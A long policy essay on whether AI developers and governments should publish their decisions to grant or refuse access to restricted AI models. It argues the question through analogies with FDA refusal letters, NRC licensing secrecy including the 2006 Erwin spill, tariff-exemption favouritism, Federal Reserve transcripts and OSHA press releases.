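Replying to critics in a Fierce Biotech report, the spokesperson said that the FDA had been strengthening how it reviews, redacts and publishes the letters, and would continue refining its approach to keep trade secrets out. The spokesperson did not promise companies the advance notice they had asked for. The FDA has also started work on a rule that would end its presumption that the existence of an application is confidential, and in April Makary asked Congress to give the agency explicit power to publish. Both steps suggest that officials wanted a firmer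 legal basis for publishing.

The FDA had until 17 October to answer the petition formally, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Pauses Release of New CRL's Following Citizen's Petition* (2026). Liu (2026) reported on 12 November, in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, that publication seemed to have stopped again. Makary, the policy's main champion, had left in May, and his temporary successor is now leaving too, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. So far the lasting gain is the publication of old letters, and the promise to release new ones promptly looks doubtful.

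Morrison expects the argument to return in 2027, when Congress must renew the law under which drug companies pay fees to the FDA. He thinks the practical obstacle is still the one Gottlieb named, which is that someone has to edit each letter quickly and consistently.

### Whether companies became more candid

The 2015 study shows how much companies left out when they expected the letters to stay secret, but no comparable count exists for the period since September 2025. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told BioSpace that companies seemed to be giving more detail about refusals, but she had not yet seen a formal quantitative analysis.

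Baral, who reads these announcements for a living, gives an example of the problem. When refusal letters were still secret, one company kept insisting that it needed more clarity about why the FDA had refused its drug. She later obtained the letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency, and found that the FDA's position had been clear and consistent throughout.

Some companies have also been candid under the new policy. In February 2026, Disc Medicine published its letter when it announced that the FDA had refused its drug for a rare disease, and its chief executive told investors that the company was proud to be part of a new standard. But one open company in 2026 proves little about the policy, because some companies were candid before it. BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* reports that in December 2024 Zealand Pharma released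 much of what was in its letter, nine months before the FDA published it.

The best indirect evidence is what lawyers tell their clients. Debevoise, in *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026), warned companies that investors could check their statements against the FDA's own words, and that any mismatch might turn up in a lawsuit. Companies that take this advice have a strong reason to be accurate. Outsiders could now apply the 2015 method to the published letters to find out whether companies have become accurate, but they would have to allow for the months in which companies may have guessed that no letter would appear.

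Investors may have gained more than patients from the FDA's real-time release of its refusal letters. BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures* reports that experts question whether informing investors is the agency's job. The benefit to patients is less visible. Barbara Mintzes, a professor of pharmacy, told The Rheumatologist in 2015 that the letters would be especially helpful when the FDA refuses a new use of a drug already on sale. Doctors can legally prescribe the drug for the refused use, so they and their patients have an immediate reason to read why the FDA turned it down.

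### What carries over to restricted models

When the FDA refuses a drug, it is judging a product. The closest AI counterpart is a developer's decision to hold back a model, which millions of would-be users might want explained. When a developer refuses one user, it is judging a person or a firm, and the reasons may involve somebody's background or weak security. Far fewer people rely on that decision. Thousands of patients may be waiting for a heart drug that the FDA refuses, but if Anthropic refuses an eight-person firm that tests hospital networks, the interested parties are the firm, its clients and perhaps its competitors.

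The dangers of disclosure differ even more. Someone who reads that a trial was too short, or that a factory kept poor records, learns almost nothing that would help them hurt anyone. The harms the petition describes are commercial. The FDA's database held more than 300 letters by April 2026 with no reported security problem, but this is no evidence that an AI developer could safely publish refusals that show attackers which defenders are poorly equipped.

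Publishing reasons also shows drug companies what evidence the regulator requires, but they can't easily fake that evidence. A company that learns the FDA wants a longer trial still has to run the trial, and the FDA will examine the data, whereas a criminal who learns that a cyber programme requires two certified testers may only need a second convincing fake certificate.

The study of press releases applies better to AI. It gives reason not to rely on the refused party's account of why it was refused, but outsiders currently often have no other source when an AI company or a government refuses someone, as in the first days after the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic.

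AI developers could also avoid much of the FDA's legal trouble, which came from changing the terms after companies had applied. Access programmes are new and applicants agree to their conditions, so a developer could state on the application form that it may publish a refusal. That would deal with the complaint about broken promises. Firms that objected could choose not to apply, though the developer might have wanted to admit some of them.

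A developer that published refusals would have to keep publishing them or announce when it stopped. In late June the FDA refused to approve a gout drug from the company Sobi, but no letter appeared in the database. Anyone who assumed the database was complete would have concluded that the FDA had not refused the drug. A hospital that checked a contractor against an AI developer's register during an unannounced pause would make the same mistake, and might hire the contractor as a result.

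## How nuclear regulators publish a licence and withhold its dangerous details

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and the plants that make their fuel, so its files describe how companies guard uranium and what could go wrong with it. Some of these files could help a reader hurt people, while an FDA refusal letter contains almost nothing that could. The NRC still publishes most of this paperwork, so it is a better guide than drug approval to whether a decision-maker can be open about a dangerous subject.

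### From application to decision

In November 2021 Nuclear Fuel Services asked the NRC for permission to purify uranium and convert it into metal at its plant in Erwin, Tennessee. The plant handles highly enriched uranium, the kind used in naval reactors and nuclear weapons. The company sent several attachments with the application and asked the NRC to keep most of them private.

According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2022), the NRC's staff asked the company in January 2022 for missing information and a public version of the environmental report, which the company supplied the next month. In April the staff sent the company questions on 36 environmental subjects, from noise to groundwater. The questions and answers are public in full, so outsiders can see the staff's concerns as well as its decision.

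Also in April, the NRC announced the application in the Federal Register and gave anyone whose interests it might affect 60 days to request a hearing. It issued a second notice on 31 August to explain how to request the documents it was withholding. The new notice listed those documents with their numbers in the NRC's public database, so neighbours of the plant could see which documents existed, although they couldn't read them.

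Eight documents stayed private, including the updated emergency plan, which people living nearby might well have wanted to read. A local resident asked for all eight. She had to show that she would probably qualify to take part in a hearing and that she needed the documents to do so, including why the public versions were not enough. The staff refused, and a panel of three judges upheld the refusal in October. She had written about earlier radiation studies and the purpose of the NRC but had not explained how the documents related to this application. Her request, the refusal and the judges' reasons are all in the public file, whereas OpenAI gives people who fail its verification checks far less information.

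Being able to read the file doesn't guarantee a hearing. A citizens' group in Erwin raised four objections to the same application, but the judges denied its request for a hearing. The group appealed, and the NRC's commissioners upheld the denial in a *Memorandum and Order*.

The text of a decision sometimes contains secrets too. On 13 April 2007 NRC judges told the parties that they had ruled on a planned uranium enrichment plant, but withheld the ruling while they checked it for proprietary and export-controlled information. They issued a redacted version on 24 April, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2007).

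The NRC still works this way. When a company applied to begin early construction of two small reactors, the NRC set a deadline of 28 April 2026 for hearing requests and explained how to request access to the withheld parts of the application.

### The rule that sorts the documents

*Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* in the Code of Federal Regulations makes the NRC's final records public unless they fall into one of nine classes. The rule expressly covers correspondence about denying, suspending and revoking licences as well as approving them.

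The classes include properly classified information, trade secrets and other confidential commercial information, and personnel files whose release would invade someone's privacy. The NRC also protects details of how a plant guards and tracks nuclear material, which the rule treats as commercial information. Some security details belong to a stricter category called Safeguards Information. The NRC (2008) tightened the rules for that category to prevent releases that might compromise the security of nuclear plants. The eight Erwin documents fell into a lower category called Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information.

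An applicant that wants information kept confidential must mark the pages concerned rather than the whole file, give the legal basis for withholding them, and usually send a sworn statement that describes the specific harm publication would cause. For commercial secrets, a senior official of the company must sign the statement. The company must also put the secret material in a separate document as far as possible.

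The NRC then considers whether the owner has kept the information private and whether it is already available elsewhere. Even if the information is a real trade secret, the NRC can publish it if the public's right to know the basis for the decision outweighs the company's competitive position. If the NRC rejects a request for secrecy, it tells the company why and says when it will release the document. The company can't get back a document that forms part of the basis for an official decision.

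An NRC applicant has to argue for confidentiality passage by passage, and the NRC makes the final decision, whereas an American exporter gets confidentiality automatically, whether or not publication would do any harm.

Readers can also detect some of the documents the NRC withholds, because it numbers the papers its staff sends to the commissioners and posts a list of them. The NRC's *Commission Papers (SECY) for 2007* omits numbers 145, 149 and 150, so a reader can ask about those papers.

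### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent reforms have changed the NRC's hearings more than its public file. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 called for faster reactor licensing, and President Trump's Executive Order 14300 then ordered a broader reform of the agency. On 26 November 2025 the NRC removed several procedural rules. One was a provision on withholding confidential information, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). The change took effect the day the Federal Register published it as *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025).

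The provision seems to have concerned competitive harm. The current rule's four factors for deciding whether information is confidential do not include harm to the owner's competitive position. If that was the change, companies can now meet the definition more easily. However, the version in force in July 2026 still makes records public by default, and the NRC still weighs a company's interest in secrecy against the public's interest in the decision.

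The law requires a hearing on every new reactor, even if nobody objects. The NRC used to hold it after its staff had finished reviewing the application, but loosened the procedure in April 2026 with *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026). In June it moved these hearings to the early stages of the review, when it thinks public input is most useful, ExchangeMonitor (2026) reports. They are now informal meetings, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026).

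The other change affects opponents more. On 30 October the NRC finalised a rule for contested hearings, in which somebody challenges an application. These hearings often used to take years. The NRC now aims to finish most of them in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will now begin as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts an objection, even if its staff is still reviewing the application. The rule was due to take effect in early December.

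The NRC's draft of that rule, published in March, would also have required opponents to put more of their case into their first filings, and reduced each side's duty to give the other documents. The NRC justified this partly by pointing out that more information is now available. If the final rule works the same way, opponents will depend more on the public file and will have to start arguing before the staff has finished its analysis.

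### The 2006 spill in Erwin

The NRC has not always followed its own default. In 2004 the Energy Department's Office of Naval Reactors found information on the NRC's website about the plant in Erwin, which has supplied the US Navy with fuel since the 1960s. It worried that the documents, taken together, could weaken the plant's security. That August the NRC began marking documents about naval work at Erwin, and at a similar plant in Virginia run by BWX Technologies, as "Official Use Only". It also removed 1,740 older documents from its public archive, according to a House committee letter in the NRC's files (2007). The NRC put the same label on the policy itself, so the public couldn't find out why it had removed the documents.

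On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the Erwin plant. Some collected in a glovebox, an enclosure for handling hazardous material, and some spilled onto the floor. *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*, an Associated Press story carried by CBS News, reports that a supervisor noticed yellow liquid running under a door into a hallway. The NRC later concluded that enough solution could have collected in the glovebox or a nearby elevator pit to start an uncontrolled nuclear reaction. Such a reaction would probably have killed at least one worker or made them acutely ill. The leak happened on the commercial side of the plant, so the policy had hidden an accident outside the naval work.

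Some officials did know about the spill in 2006. The NRC's chairman, Klein (2007), told Congress that the NRC had spoken to the mayor of Erwin within weeks of the spill and had sent its inspection report to Tennessee's radiation agency that June. The public had to wait until April 2007, when the NRC named the plant in its annual report to Congress after a special vote by the commissioners. Local television reported the spill on 8 May, fourteen months after it happened.

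In the meantime, on 21 February 2007, the NRC had changed the company's licence with an order that required, among other things, an independent review of the plant's safety culture. Anyone adversely affected by the order could request a hearing within 20 days. But the order was marked "Official Use Only", so the deadline passed before the people of Erwin could learn of this right. Klein admitted that the NRC "did not explicitly address" the effect on hearing rights when it adopted the policy.

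The NRC published the order in full on 30 July because the text did not identify current security issues (*Notice of Publication of Confirmatory Order and Opportunity for Hearing*, NRC, 2007). The order still disclosed that the plant had failed part of a mock attack in March 2006 and that two guards had deliberately skipped a vehicle search in 2005. A decision-maker can sometimes publish even a security failure once it is out of date. This time people could use their right to request a hearing, and the NRC received six requests.

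On 31 August 2007 the commissioners overturned the policy. By then about 1,900 documents written about the two plants since January 2004 were not public, according to the NRC (2007), in addition to the 1,740 older documents it had taken down. The commissioners told the staff to release enough of the 1,900, with sensitive passages blacked out, to give the public a record of how the NRC had overseen the plants. The staff had already found 60 licensing actions and six orders, some concerning other fuel plants, that it could now publish. It expected to finish the review in May 2008.

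The NRC promised to remove the sensitive parts of future documents about the two plants and publish the rest. By the end of December it had again announced a proposed licence change at Erwin and invited hearing requests, in its *Notice of License Amendment Request of Nuclear Fuel Services, Inc* (2007). Its practice at the same plant had become much more open by the time of the 2021 application, when eight withheld documents appeared on a public list. But the 2007 reform covered only two plants, as OMB Watch's *NRC to Release Documents on Spill* pointed out.

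### The Saudi authorisations

The Energy Department makes a related kind of decision with much less publicity. It authorises American companies to share nuclear knowledge, including documents and expertise, with foreign countries. These decisions are called Part 810 authorisations, after the section of the regulations that governs them.

In March 2019 The Daily Beast, a news site, revealed that Energy Secretary Rick Perry had authorised companies to do nuclear work in Saudi Arabia, which planned to build at least two nuclear power plants. Lawmakers counted at least six authorisations, according to Al-Monitor (2019). The authorisations allowed preliminary work but not shipments of equipment for a plant, a source told the news agency quoted by Daily Sabah (2019). The Energy Department said each company had asked in writing for its authorisation to stay private.

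In this case, the department departed from its normal practice because the companies asked it to. It often keeps such authorisations in a room at its headquarters where the public can read them, and a House aide said that earlier ones for Saudi Arabia, from the Obama administration, were available there (Malaysiakini's *US energy secretary unsure if Saudi nuclear approvals came after Khashoggi killing*).

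Al-Monitor reported that the department also refused at first to tell lawmakers which companies had received the authorisations or what technology they covered. But the department did say it had not authorised any enrichment or reprocessing technology, according to The Hill's *US firms secretly approved for Saudi Arabia nuclear work*. This reassurance was important because both can produce material for weapons.

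Many lawmakers also wanted the dates of the authorisations. Saudi agents had murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a Washington Post commentator who lived in the United States, in October 2018, and Perry could not say whether he had approved any since then. On 2 April 2019 Representative Brad Sherman wrote to the department asking for details. He accepted that companies needed to protect information from competitors but argued that Congress had to know enough to do its job (Arms Control Today's *Congress Seeks Light on U.S. Nuclear Transfers*). On the same day, two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, asked for the contents of the authorisations.

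Officials briefed House staff that month, but the dates did not become public until 4 June, when Senator Tim Kaine announced that the department had granted two of seven authorisations after the murder. Kaine obtained the dates only after more than two months of requests and a direct appeal from the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, according to Arms Control Today's *Saudi Nuclear Permissions Granted After Murder* (2019).

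Arms Control Wonk's *KSA and Part 810* defended the department, concluding that it had acted within its authority and warning that calling the authorisations "secret" could wrongly imply that they were irregular or illegal. It still said that Congress should be told what was in them. The department also had a real commercial interest to protect, since American companies were competing with South Korean and Russian ones for the Saudi contract. The names and technologies might have helped those competitors, but the dates would have been of little use to them.

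A company would have needed a licence from the NRC to export a reactor to Saudi Arabia. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation* (2019) explains that such exports also require a formal cooperation agreement with the buyer's government. The NRC announces applications for its export licences, so the public can learn about a proposed sale before the decision. By contrast, the public learned of the applications for the Saudi authorisations from the press, after the department had approved them.

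### Could an AI access file be split in the same way?

The Navy had reason to worry about the plant's security, and the companies had reason to worry about their competitors. But in both cases the harm came from hiding that decisions had been made. People in Erwin could not request a hearing on an order they did not know about, and Congress could not ask about the timing of authorisations it did not know existed. If a decision-maker withholds only the dangerous details, outsiders can at least dispute whether it has withheld too much. NRC Commissioner Edward McGaffigan made a similar distinction after the spill, when he called keeping information from terrorists "entirely separate" from dealing with an event that could have killed a worker.

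Governments could fairly easily publish decisions about whole AI models in the same way, withholding the dangerous details. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, it could have announced the order and its legal basis that evening and kept the technical evidence private. The White House could likewise publish its review procedure without the classified tests.

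Decisions about individual users are harder to publish, because the user's name may be the dangerous detail. Everyone in Erwin already knew where the plant was, but most attackers don't know which small contractor has a powerful cyber model, and a public register could reveal it. A developer could publish a numbered entry with the date and level of access and the words "name withheld for security reasons". A legislator or auditor could then ask about entry 212, much as a reader can ask about a missing number on the NRC's list.

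This would still leave some risk. The Navy complained in 2004 that harmless documents became revealing when someone combined enough of them, and the same could happen with hundreds of register entries. The commissioners changed the NRC's policy in 2007 because they decided the extra security didn't justify hiding nearly everything, not because the Navy had been proved wrong.

The two cases also differ over who decides what stays secret. Under the NRC's rule, a company must explain how disclosure would cause harm, and the agency decides. The Energy Department gave the companies the secrecy they asked for. Anthropic was closer to the Energy Department's approach when it granted its early Glasswing partners' requests for confidentiality. It could instead require each access holder to give a specific reason for secrecy. A water company could probably give a good one, and a security vendor that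 advertises its access would not need to.

The NRC spent months on the Erwin application, but Anthropic and OpenAI decide too many applications, too quickly, to black out sensitive passages in every file by hand. They could instead copy the NRC's requirement to put secret material in a separate document. One page of the application form could hold the facts that the developer may publish, and an attachment that it never publishes could hold the identity documents, client details and test reports. In 2007 the NRC expected to need about eight months to sort through papers that it had not divided this way.

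Residents of Erwin could also act on the order once they had read it, because federal law gives people affected by a licence change the right to request a hearing. People have no equivalent right when Anthropic or OpenAI admits or refuses a user. If either company published these decisions, a refused hospital contractor could see that a competitor had been admitted, but nobody would have to hear the contractor's complaint.

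## Whose behaviour publicity would improve: the accountability and deterrence arguments

The accountability argument is about how publicity would change the behaviour of deciders, and the deterrence argument is about its effect on applicants and holders. Both depend on how people respond to being watched, which economists have measured among central bankers and employers.

### The accountability argument

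The accountability argument has four premises:

1. Access to a restricted model gives the holder a large advantage.
2. People who hand out large advantages unobserved make errors and favour their friends.
3. Outsiders can detect the errors and favouritism only if the decider publishes its decisions.
4. No narrower audience, such as a court or an auditor, would do as well.

Someone who accepts all four should want deciders to publish to everyone. Someone who rejects only the last should be content with confidential reporting.

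In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the progressive Center for American Progress warns that, under the unpublished White House framework, officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to new models before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. His example is hypothetical, and nobody has reported that it happened. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly argues that vague criteria and weak checks leave officials free to punish companies they dislike and reward their friends.

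### What access is worth

Access is most valuable when it lasts a long time and the holder can't get anything similar elsewhere. OpenAI began its limited launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and the administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July, so approved customers had less than two weeks' head start. Organisations that joined Project Glasswing in April had about six months before Anthropic gave others a public way to apply for its Mythos models. In six months, a security company could win a lot of customers from rivals that lack such a model. Two weeks would matter much less to most firms, though a political campaign might value them highly just before an election.

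The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out that a company that knows what a review involves has an advantage, because it can plan for the review while its competitors have to guess. The coalition that wrote to the White House in September made the same complaint.

The premise is weaker when a single company makes the decision. Companies can usually choose their customers, and a firm that one developer refuses may be able to use another's model. A government refusal can cover every developer, leaving the firm no alternative. The accountability argument therefore applies more strongly to the White House than to Anthropic or OpenAI, although it applies to them too if their models have no close substitute.

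### Evidence of favouritism

Nobody can yet test for favouritism in access to AI models, but researchers have tested for it in a similar programme. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods and let importers apply for exemptions, one product at a time. The Office of the US Trade Representative decided each case and was supposed to consider whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether substitutes were available outside China, and whether the product mattered to China's industrial strategy.

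Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, matched 7,015 applications from listed companies with the campaign contributions the companies' political committees had made in the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed. The office approved 14.6 per cent of the applications. After allowing for the official criteria and for differences between firms and industries, the researchers found that increasing contributions to Republicans, who held the White House, by one standard deviation (a measure of how much firms typically differ) raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points. The same increase in contributions to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. Judging by share prices, an approval was worth about $51 million to the median company.

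Donations aren't random, so some other difference between firms could explain part of this. The researchers got similar results when they left out Republican-leaning states and the industries that gave most to Republicans. Applications that met the official criteria also did better, so politics influenced the decisions but didn't replace the criteria. The data cover only President Trump's first administration.

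The trade office showed this bias even though it posted applications and decisions online, with the companies' names. Investors even seem to have expected the bias, since share prices rose less when a company that favoured Republicans won an exemption. Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials can sell political favours "in the open".

They also examined exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs, which the Commerce Department handled separately. The department posted the applications for public comment, and an inspector general, a government watchdog, oversaw the process. Among 14,671 applications, political spending had no detectable effect on the outcomes. Both programmes published their applications, so publication alone can't explain the difference between them. The inspector general's oversight is the obvious explanation, but the approval rate may also have mattered. The department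 approved nearly 89 per cent of these applications, which leaves less room for favours than a programme that refuses most applicants.

### What outsiders can detect

Fotak and colleagues could find the bias only because the trade office published refusals as well as approvals. Suppose an AI register listed 100 holders of access, 60 of whom had given money to the governing party. The process might have favoured donors, or it might have been fair and 60 per cent of all applicants were donors. Readers could not tell which from a register of grants alone.

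Short lists also make bias hard to detect. Suppose donors had an approval rate four percentage points higher than other applicants, with overall approval near the tariff programme's 14.6 per cent. Researchers would need more than 600 applicants in each group to distinguish the gap clearly from chance. The list attached to the Commerce Secretary's June letter to Anthropic covered just over 100 organisations. Even if the government had published that list along with every refusal, researchers could not have detected a bias of that size.

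Publicity would make gross favouritism easier for outsiders to detect. If the government gave the RNC access to a model but refused the DNC, the DNC would know about its own refusal and have every reason to announce it, so publishing the grant to the RNC would be enough to expose the difference in treatment. Officials might reply that the DNC's security was too weak, and mention that Russian hackers stole its emails in 2016. The DNC could answer that this is exactly why it needs the model. To judge who was right, outsiders would need to see a rule written before either committee applied.

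The press can discover some decisions that the government doesn't publish. Londoño notes that the public learned from the media that another company had raised the concerns about Fable. But leaks are more likely to expose restrictions than favours, because a company that loses access has a reason to complain and one that gains it usually doesn't. Complaints are also unreliable evidence, as with the drug companies that misreported their refusals.

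Even a complete published list of refusals could miss some denials of access. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI described the clearance process for GPT-5.6 as sharing customers' names with the government and getting feedback. If an official objected to a name and OpenAI quietly dropped it, the customer might never have applied, so there might be no refusal to list. To capture such cases, the government would also have to record the names it objected to.

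### Whether a court, legislature or auditor would do better

The strongest reply to the accountability argument is that an overseer with the full file can see far more than the public could. An auditor can read identity checks, test reports and internal emails that would be unsafe to publish. If a political appointee had removed the DNC from a list, an inspector general might find the message in which it happened, while a reader of the public register would see only that the DNC was missing. An auditor could also repeat Fotak and colleagues' test using every applicant's name and publish only the result.

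This reply is right about the contents of the file, and the steel and aluminium programme partly supports it. But overseers must exist and be willing to look. Anthropic and OpenAI have no inspector general. According to Axios, the White House shared the details of its framework only with the participating companies, which are poorly placed to check it for favouritism.

A legislature can demand files, and several senators have asked for information about the framework. But the Center for American Progress says the current Congress might not hold hearings for fear of upsetting the administration. In the RNC example, members of the governing party would be investigating an advantage that helped them get elected.

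Courts are more independent but slow, and nobody can challenge a decision they don't know about. Protect Democracy sued to obtain the White House framework on 1 September, but Conner still described it as unpublished on 13 October, three weeks before the midterm elections. A court might eventually order the government to publish it, but a party that had been left out could not have waited that long.

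The premise that no narrower audience would do as well as the public is therefore false for the application and the detailed reasons, where an auditor would do better. The premise is much stronger for the rule and for the fact that a decision exists, because overseers often depend on outsiders to tell them where to look. Conner and Londoño both want publication and formal checks. Conner asks Congress to require disclosure and guarantee access to the courts. Londoño argues that a proper licensing system would publish its reasoning and let companies appeal.

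### Revealing actions and revealing consequences

The accountability argument also assumes that people decide better when they know they are being watched. Prat (2004), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that this depends on whether the audience sees an expert's actions or the consequences of those actions. For an investor in a fund, the manager's share purchases are actions and the fund's returns are consequences.

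In Prat's example, a fund manager chooses between large, established companies and small technology firms. Judging small firms takes more skill, so a manager who picks them looks clever. If investors can see the portfolio, the manager may buy technology shares even when private research favours the large companies. Investors then get worse decisions and can no longer tell good managers from bad ones, because everyone buys the same shares. If investors see only the returns, the manager does best by following the research.

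The same thing could happen to someone who reviews applications for access. Suppose half of all applicants are dangerous and half of all reviewers are skilled. Skilled reviewers spot 90 per cent of dangerous applicants, and weak ones spot 50 per cent. Both groups wrongly suspect some harmless applicants, 28 per cent for skilled reviewers and 30 per cent for weak ones. If reviewers follow their own judgement, and the public later learns the truth about each applicant, these are the chances that a given reviewer is skilled:

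| Decision | Applicant was harmless | Applicant was dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 51% | 17% |
| Refused | 48% | 64% |

With these numbers, a reviewer who privately thinks an applicant is harmless is right about 70 per cent of the time. If the reviewer admits the applicant, the public's estimate of the chance that the reviewer is skilled will average 0.70 × 51 + 0.30 × 17, or about 41 per cent. If the reviewer refuses, it will average 0.70 × 48 + 0.30 × 64, or about 53 per cent. A reviewer who cares only about looking skilled will therefore refuse an applicant who is probably harmless.

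In practice the public would rarely learn whether a refused applicant was dangerous, which makes refusal even more attractive. Someone who saw only the refusal would put the chance that the reviewer was skilled at about 60 per cent. Reviewers would also have a reason to prefer famous companies to small or foreign ones, because nobody would blame them much for trusting a famous company.

If the public saw only whether each decision had turned out well, the reviewer would do best to follow their own judgement. For AI access, this information would include how many access holders misused the model and how many software flaws they fixed. But refusals have almost no visible consequences, because a developer can't count the refused firms that would have used the model well.

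The expert in Prat's model has no favourites and cares only about seeming competent. The model therefore gives reason to doubt that publishing individual decisions would reduce honest errors, but much less reason to doubt that publishing them would reduce favouritism, since an official who wants to help a friend would rather nobody saw the decision.

Prat also finds that revealing actions is safer when the audience can see their consequences too. A manager who buys technology shares just to look clever will tend to earn poor returns, and investors who see both the trades and the returns will notice. This supports publishing access decisions after a delay, once misuse has had time to come to light.

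Secrecy of this kind is hard to maintain, because people most want to examine decisions afterwards in the cases where secrecy was most useful beforehand. A developer might promise its reviewers to keep their decisions secret, but after a serious attack legislators would demand the files. Reviewers who expect this may decide more cautiously from the start.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Economists have tested for these effects in the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help prepare the minutes, and members thought the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later extended the policy to new ones, with a five-year delay.

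Members had therefore spoken for years without expecting publication, until that expectation suddenly changed. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would replace real debate with "a sterile set of bland pronouncements."

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to sort the words spoken at 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006 into topics. They compared newer members with experienced ones, because the economy had also changed since 1993 and comparing meetings before and after that year wouldn't have been enough. Newer members have more to gain from impressing people, so publication should affect them more.

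They found both effects. In the first part of each meeting, members present prepared views of the economy. After 1993, newer members used more numbers in this part and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests that they were preparing more. The second part is a less scripted discussion of what to do, and the chairman speaks first. In this part, newer members spoke less often after 1993, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

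To compare the two effects, the researchers measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues talked about later. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain in preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. But influence over topics is an indirect measure, and the study doesn't show whether the committee set better interest rates.

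This evidence supports the claim that publication would make officials guarded, which critics of the FDA's letters made without any measurements. Reviewers of AI applications might check certificates and references more thoroughly if they knew outsiders would read the result, but they might also become less willing to argue for an unusual applicant. A developer could try to keep the benefit and avoid some of the harm by publishing a record of the checks but not the reviewers' discussion. The committee's members also changed their behaviour even though nobody would read their words for five years, so publishing after a long delay can still improve behaviour, but it can also still encourage conformity.

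### When exposure deters misuse

Suppose a holder could gain an amount G by misusing a model, for example by reselling access. The decider detects misuse with probability p and imposes a penalty S, such as ending access and suing. If the decider also publishes the holder's name, the holder loses a further amount L as clients leave. The threat deters a holder who weighs up gains and losses in this way if

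p(S + L) > G.

Suppose an access holder would gain 100 from misuse, with a 0.2 chance of detection and a penalty of 300 if detected. Without publicity, the expected loss is 0.2 × 300 = 60, so the holder gains from misuse on average. If publicity adds a loss of 250 on detection, the expected loss rises to 0.2 × 550 = 110, which is more than the gain. With these numbers, any publicity loss above 200 is enough to make misuse a losing choice.

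A decider could get the same result without naming anyone by raising the chance of detection to just over one in three, since the original penalty would then be enough. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, better monitoring may be a realistic alternative to publicity.

The loss from publicity also varies greatly between holders. A firm that tests hospital networks depends on its clients' trust and could lose most of its business. A criminal who set up a fake company would lose only that company and could register another the following week. A foreign intelligence service working through a front company would be in much the same position. Publicity would therefore mostly improve the behaviour of established firms that might otherwise cut corners, for instance by sharing accounts or testing a client's network without the required approval. It would do little to deter the criminals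 and foreign intelligence services that governments fear most.

Mistakes weaken deterrence as well. Suppose the decider wrongly punishes and names 2% of innocent holders. An innocent holder then expects to lose 0.02 × 550 = 11. A holder who misuses the model expects to gain 100 and lose 110, a net loss of 10, so misuse is now slightly better than honesty. OpenAI has already removed some accounts by mistake, so a decider should be very sure of its facts before it publishes a name.

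### The honest applicant who stays away

Publishing refusals can also deter people the decider would like to admit. Suppose the firm that tests hospital networks values access at 50 and thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of being refused. If the decider publishes the refusal, the firm expects to lose clients worth 120. Its expected gain from applying is 0.7 × 50 = 35 and its expected loss is 0.3 × 120 = 36, so it doesn't apply.

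If refusals were private, the firm would have applied, and the decider would probably have granted it access. Instead, hospitals lose a better-equipped contractor, and nobody's behaviour improves.

Suppose instead that a criminal applies through a fake company, values access at 100 and has a 90 per cent chance of refusal. Applying is worth 10 on average, and publishing the refusal would not lower that, because the fake company has no reputation to lose. Publishing refusals would therefore drive away some honest applicants but not the dishonest ones, the opposite of what the decider wants.

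The honest firm's decision is very close, and other kinds of publication could change it. If the decider published a clear rule, the firm could check its documents before applying and might reduce its risk of refusal to 10 per cent. It would then expect to gain 45 and lose 12. If the decider also published the reason for a refusal, and clients could see that the firm had only lacked a certificate, the loss from stigma might fall from 120 to 40. Even with a 30 per cent chance of refusal, the expected loss would then be 12.

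The tariff programme provides some evidence about stigma. Fotak and colleagues found that share prices fell by only about 0.1 per cent over the five days around a refusal, compared with a rise of about 0.5 per cent around an approval. They suggest that investors already expected most applications to fail. A refusal probably carries little stigma when almost everyone is refused, but it could be very damaging when nearly everyone is admitted. A tariff refusal also doesn't suggest that a company is dishonest, so these figures may understate the harm a refusal would do to a security firm.

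### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence that publicity deters bad behaviour comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Each year, OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 per cent of the workplaces they regulate. In May 2009, OSHA headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three regions. Offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. In April 2009, when some regions already had a similar rule, a release described violations at a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, including a lack of standard guardrails, and the local paper ran the story the same day.

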